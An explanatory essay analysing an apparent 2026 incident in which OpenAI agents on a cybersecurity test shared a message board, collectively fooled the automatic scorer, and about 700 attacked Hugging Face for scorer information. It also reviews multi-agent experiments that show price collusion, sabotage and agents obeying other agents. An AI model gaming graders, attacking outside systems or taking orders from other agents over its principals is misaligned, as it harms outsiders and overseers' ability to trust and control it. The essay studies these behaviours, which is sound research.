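The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a practice program. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them in parallel and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of their motives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to study the records at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

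Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked together to make the automatic scorer pass these tasks anyway. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find information about the scorer. Their cooperation harmed outsiders, as the high prices did in the pricing experiments.

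Self-interest can explain much of this cooperation, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 cited helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. However, a purely self-interested agent could have let others do the work and used their results, and METR noticed no such free riding. Agents mostly shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

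The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk are harder to explain. Some agents tried things that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the result. Some arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

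These agents often seemed to have very little to lose by volunteering. Many had already obtained an answer by breaking the rules and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One agent with a large budget left hesitated before agreeing to end its run early. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational." Even a slight preference for helping is enough to make an agent volunteer if it expects to score nothing. In fact the scorer would have accepted the answers, so these agents gave up points they had not expected to get.

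This evidence has limits. METR's investigators relied on AI models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

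### A reward for the whole team

One explanation is that the agents had learned to give up their own scores in earlier training, where they received a group reward. Suppose five agents each have a 0.1 chance of solving their tasks alone, and a solved task is worth one point. If one agent gives up its own attempt to help the other four, their chances rise to 0.3 each.

| Expected points (invented numbers) | All five work alone | One gives up and helps |
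|---|---|---|
| The helper | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The group | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Training that rewards each agent for its own points discourages helping, because helping lowers the helper's reward from 0.1 to zero. If every agent instead receives the group's total, helping raises the helper's reward from 0.5 to 1.2, so training encourages it. Under this group reward, helping is worthwhile whenever it raises the other four agents' chances above 0.125, since at that level they together earn 0.5, the same as the group earns without help.

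In a larger group, giving up an attempt can be worthwhile even if the benefit to each member is much smaller. Among 1,200 agents with a 10% chance of success each, one agent should give up its attempt even if that raises each other agent's chance by only 0.01 percentage points.

Sacrifice learned this way would not be emergent, because the group reward removes the dilemma. Selecting on the group's total had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues evolved shared drives. The language-model agents would have carried the habit into a test that no longer rewarded it. They were not being trained during the test, so losing points could not have taught them to stop.

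OpenAI's explanation covers part of this. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to work together, which OpenAI attributes to "generalization from multi-agent training". OpenAI adds in its technical report on the incident that training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases became much more common.

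That statement is about communication, not self-sacrifice, and it does not mention group reward. An agent could learn that working with others raises its own score without learning to give that score up. Group reward is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI has used team rewards before, for example to train agents for the video game Dota 2. But this explanation also requires that the agents had their own scores to lose during training, and an assistant that only reports to a coordinating agent has none.

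### Following another agent's instructions

A rival explanation is that the agents were doing what they were told. A model that often works for a coordinating agent may learn to carry out instructions without working out how they serve the larger task. It might then treat messages from unfamiliar agents the same way. METR thinks the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the action it was considering was unauthorized. When another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead.

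Shared rewards may play a part here too, since the assistant's reward could depend on the coordinator's success. The two explanations differ in whether the agent learned to weigh the group's benefit or to obey. An experimenter could tell them apart by varying the benefit and the request separately. The predictions below use the same five agents.

| Situation | Agents that weigh the group's benefit | Agents that follow instructions |
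|---|---|---|
| Helping would raise the others' chances only to 0.11, and another agent asks for help | Keep working on their own tasks | Give up their attempts |
| Helping would raise the others' chances to 0.3, but nobody asks | Give up their attempts | Keep working on their own tasks |
| Helping would raise the others' chances to 0.3 and another agent asks, but the helper has a 0.9 chance of solving its own task | Keep working on their own tasks | Give up their attempts |

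In the last row the group expects 1.3 points if the helper keeps working and 1.2 if it gives up.

The July cases fit both explanations. One agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," which sounds like obedience. It then tried to delay for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. When it decided to go ahead, it cited the result's value to many others and the low value of its own score, which sounds more like weighing the group's benefit.

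Other agents acted without orders. Soon after one agent suggested reporting on the scoring, the first volunteers arranged to do so, before the coordinating agent had assigned anyone. The agent that suggested it later cancelled its own experiment, judging that the result would add too little to justify the risk to its task. Some agents that read the board refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

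The recruiters' messages make the cause especially hard to identify. A typical message told an agent to volunteer and explained how many others would benefit, so either part could have persuaded it.

### Anthropic's agents

Less than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their accounts, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported mixed results from groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They specialized, built their own tools and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and searched less of the code. Where both methods covered the same code, they were about equally efficient.

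Agents with conflicting interests cooperated in some experiments but not in others. In one, three to eight agents set prices for identical goods, each seeking its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny when they didn't. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

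Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With two older models, most runs ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their assigned languages.

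Anthropic concludes that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", which counts against a simple form of convergence. This might also suggest that a difference in training made OpenAI's agents more self-sacrificing, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two companies' agents differed in underlying model, later training, tasks, instructions and number of agents. Anthropic also does not say whether its models had multi-agent training, so the two companies' agents may not differ in the one respect that matters here.

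OpenAI's cases came to light because the agents had cooperated on such a large scale, whereas Anthropic chose its experiments to expose problems. Anthropic came closest to asking an agent to give up its own task for another's in the rewriting task, where the goals were incompatible, so at most one agent could succeed. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could in principle all have passed.

### Training the same model in different ways

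A controlled experiment would start from a single base model and change only the training:

1. Train some copies in teams of five with a message board, and reward each agent for its own score.
2. Train other copies in the same teams, but give each agent the team's average score. Using the average instead of the total keeps the rewards similar in size.
3. Train a third set of copies on the same tasks alone, with no multi-agent training.
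4. Put all the trained models into new teams and score each agent separately. Give each agent a chance to abandon its attempt and help the others, and vary the benefit, the request and the agent's own prospects as in the earlier table.

If only the copies with group reward gave up their attempts, that would strongly support the group-reward explanation. To test whether the agents were instead just obeying requests, the experimenter could add copies trained as assistants, which would earn reward when their coordinator succeeded but have no scores of their own. If these copies also gave up their attempts whenever another agent asked, obedience would be enough to explain the behaviour.

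The experimenter should repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because even a thousand tests of one trained model show the results of only one training run. The test should also look like ordinary work, so that the models are less likely to recognize it as a test.

Training could then continue with individual scores, to show how long a habit of sacrifice lasts once it loses the agent points.

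### What the models had already read

Unlike the agents in Gathering or Cleanup, language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward. That writing includes war stories about soldiers who die for their comrades, textbooks that recommend tit-for-tat and arguments about what people owe one another. A model might give up its score because good team members make such sacrifices in the stories it was trained on. The agents' talk of a "collective" and of altruism could also come from this writing.

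Starting every copy from the same base model deals with part of this problem. Suppose the experiment gave these results:

| Training (invented data) | Agents that give up their attempts |
|---|---|
| Base model, before any further training | 30% |
| Alone | 30% |
| In teams, with individual reward | 15% |
| In teams, with group reward | 70% |

Group reward would then have raised the rate by 40 percentage points compared with training alone, and individual reward in teams would have halved it. But neither kind of reward would explain the original 30%. Group reward might also have worked so well only because the model had already learned about self-sacrifice. A network that started with random weights might never have tried it.

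The companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between the models would be weak evidence of convergence, just as a trait shared by related mammals is weak evidence that it evolved separately in each. Experiments with networks that were never trained on text are better evidence of what reward alone can produce, even though those networks are much less capable.

Models trained on similar text do not all behave alike. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes showed this with the donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). In each exchange, one agent decides how much of a resource to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount, so giving leaves the donor with less but increases the group's total. The agents played over several generations, and later generations learned from earlier ones.

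A perfectly cooperative society could have accumulated 32,000 units. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, gives the approximate results:

| Model | Units accumulated |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | A few hundred |
| GPT-4o | Almost no growth |

The Claude agents also became more generous over time, but they reached at most about a sixth of what full cooperation would have produced. These totals exaggerate the differences in generosity, because gains compound. A society whose wealth grows by 50% a round has twice as much after ten rounds as one whose wealth grows by 40%.

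All three models are now old, and their ranking may not hold for newer ones. Claude agents again did best as a group in Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiments, but those used different games, Clean Up and Harvest, so they are not replications. The donor game cannot show why the models differed, because their makers trained them on different text and with different methods.

### One run for each society

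The same difficulty affects a more elaborate comparison of models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents into a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, planning and remembering. Agents could help or attack each other, and they could pass laws with 70% of the vote. They lost abilities if they did not maintain their resources.

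Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns for up to 15 days. Four had agents based on a single model, and the fifth had a mixture. The table lists the survivors reported in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study using the same platform, and adds details from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

| Model | Runs | Survivors out of ten | Crimes |
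|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 0, within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0, within seven days | 2 |

Neither crime nor survival directly measures cooperation. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another, but they died because they neglected their own survival, which looks more like incompetence than selfishness. The Claude agents approved 98% of the proposals they voted on. This could mean that they were good at reaching agreement or, as Anthropic's experiments would suggest, that ten copies of one model tend to have the same opinion.

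The larger problem is that each model had only one run. If every model had the same 50% chance of keeping its whole population alive, and otherwise lost everyone, four runs would still split evenly, as these did, 37.5% of the time. Having ten agents in each town does not help much, because they react to one another. One early theft could set off a series of reprisals that would not happen in a second run.

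The gap between no crimes and 683 probably reflects a difference between the models, since copies of a model tend to behave alike, but only further runs could show how much of it was luck. If there were ten runs with each model, and Claude's population survived all of its runs and Grok's survived none, luck would be a very poor explanation. The odds of that result would be about one in a million if both populations had a 50% chance of surviving each run. The platform normally gives agents live news and weather, which would differ between runs on different dates, but experimenters can switch these off.

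Only three of the ten agents in the mixed town remained. Akkil and colleagues report that agents based on the same model behaved differently there than they did among their own copies, and they argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. Guo and colleagues' results with mixed teams suggest the same. A single mixed town cannot show which of the other agents caused the change, so the next experiment should change the mixture one model at a time and run each version repeatedly.
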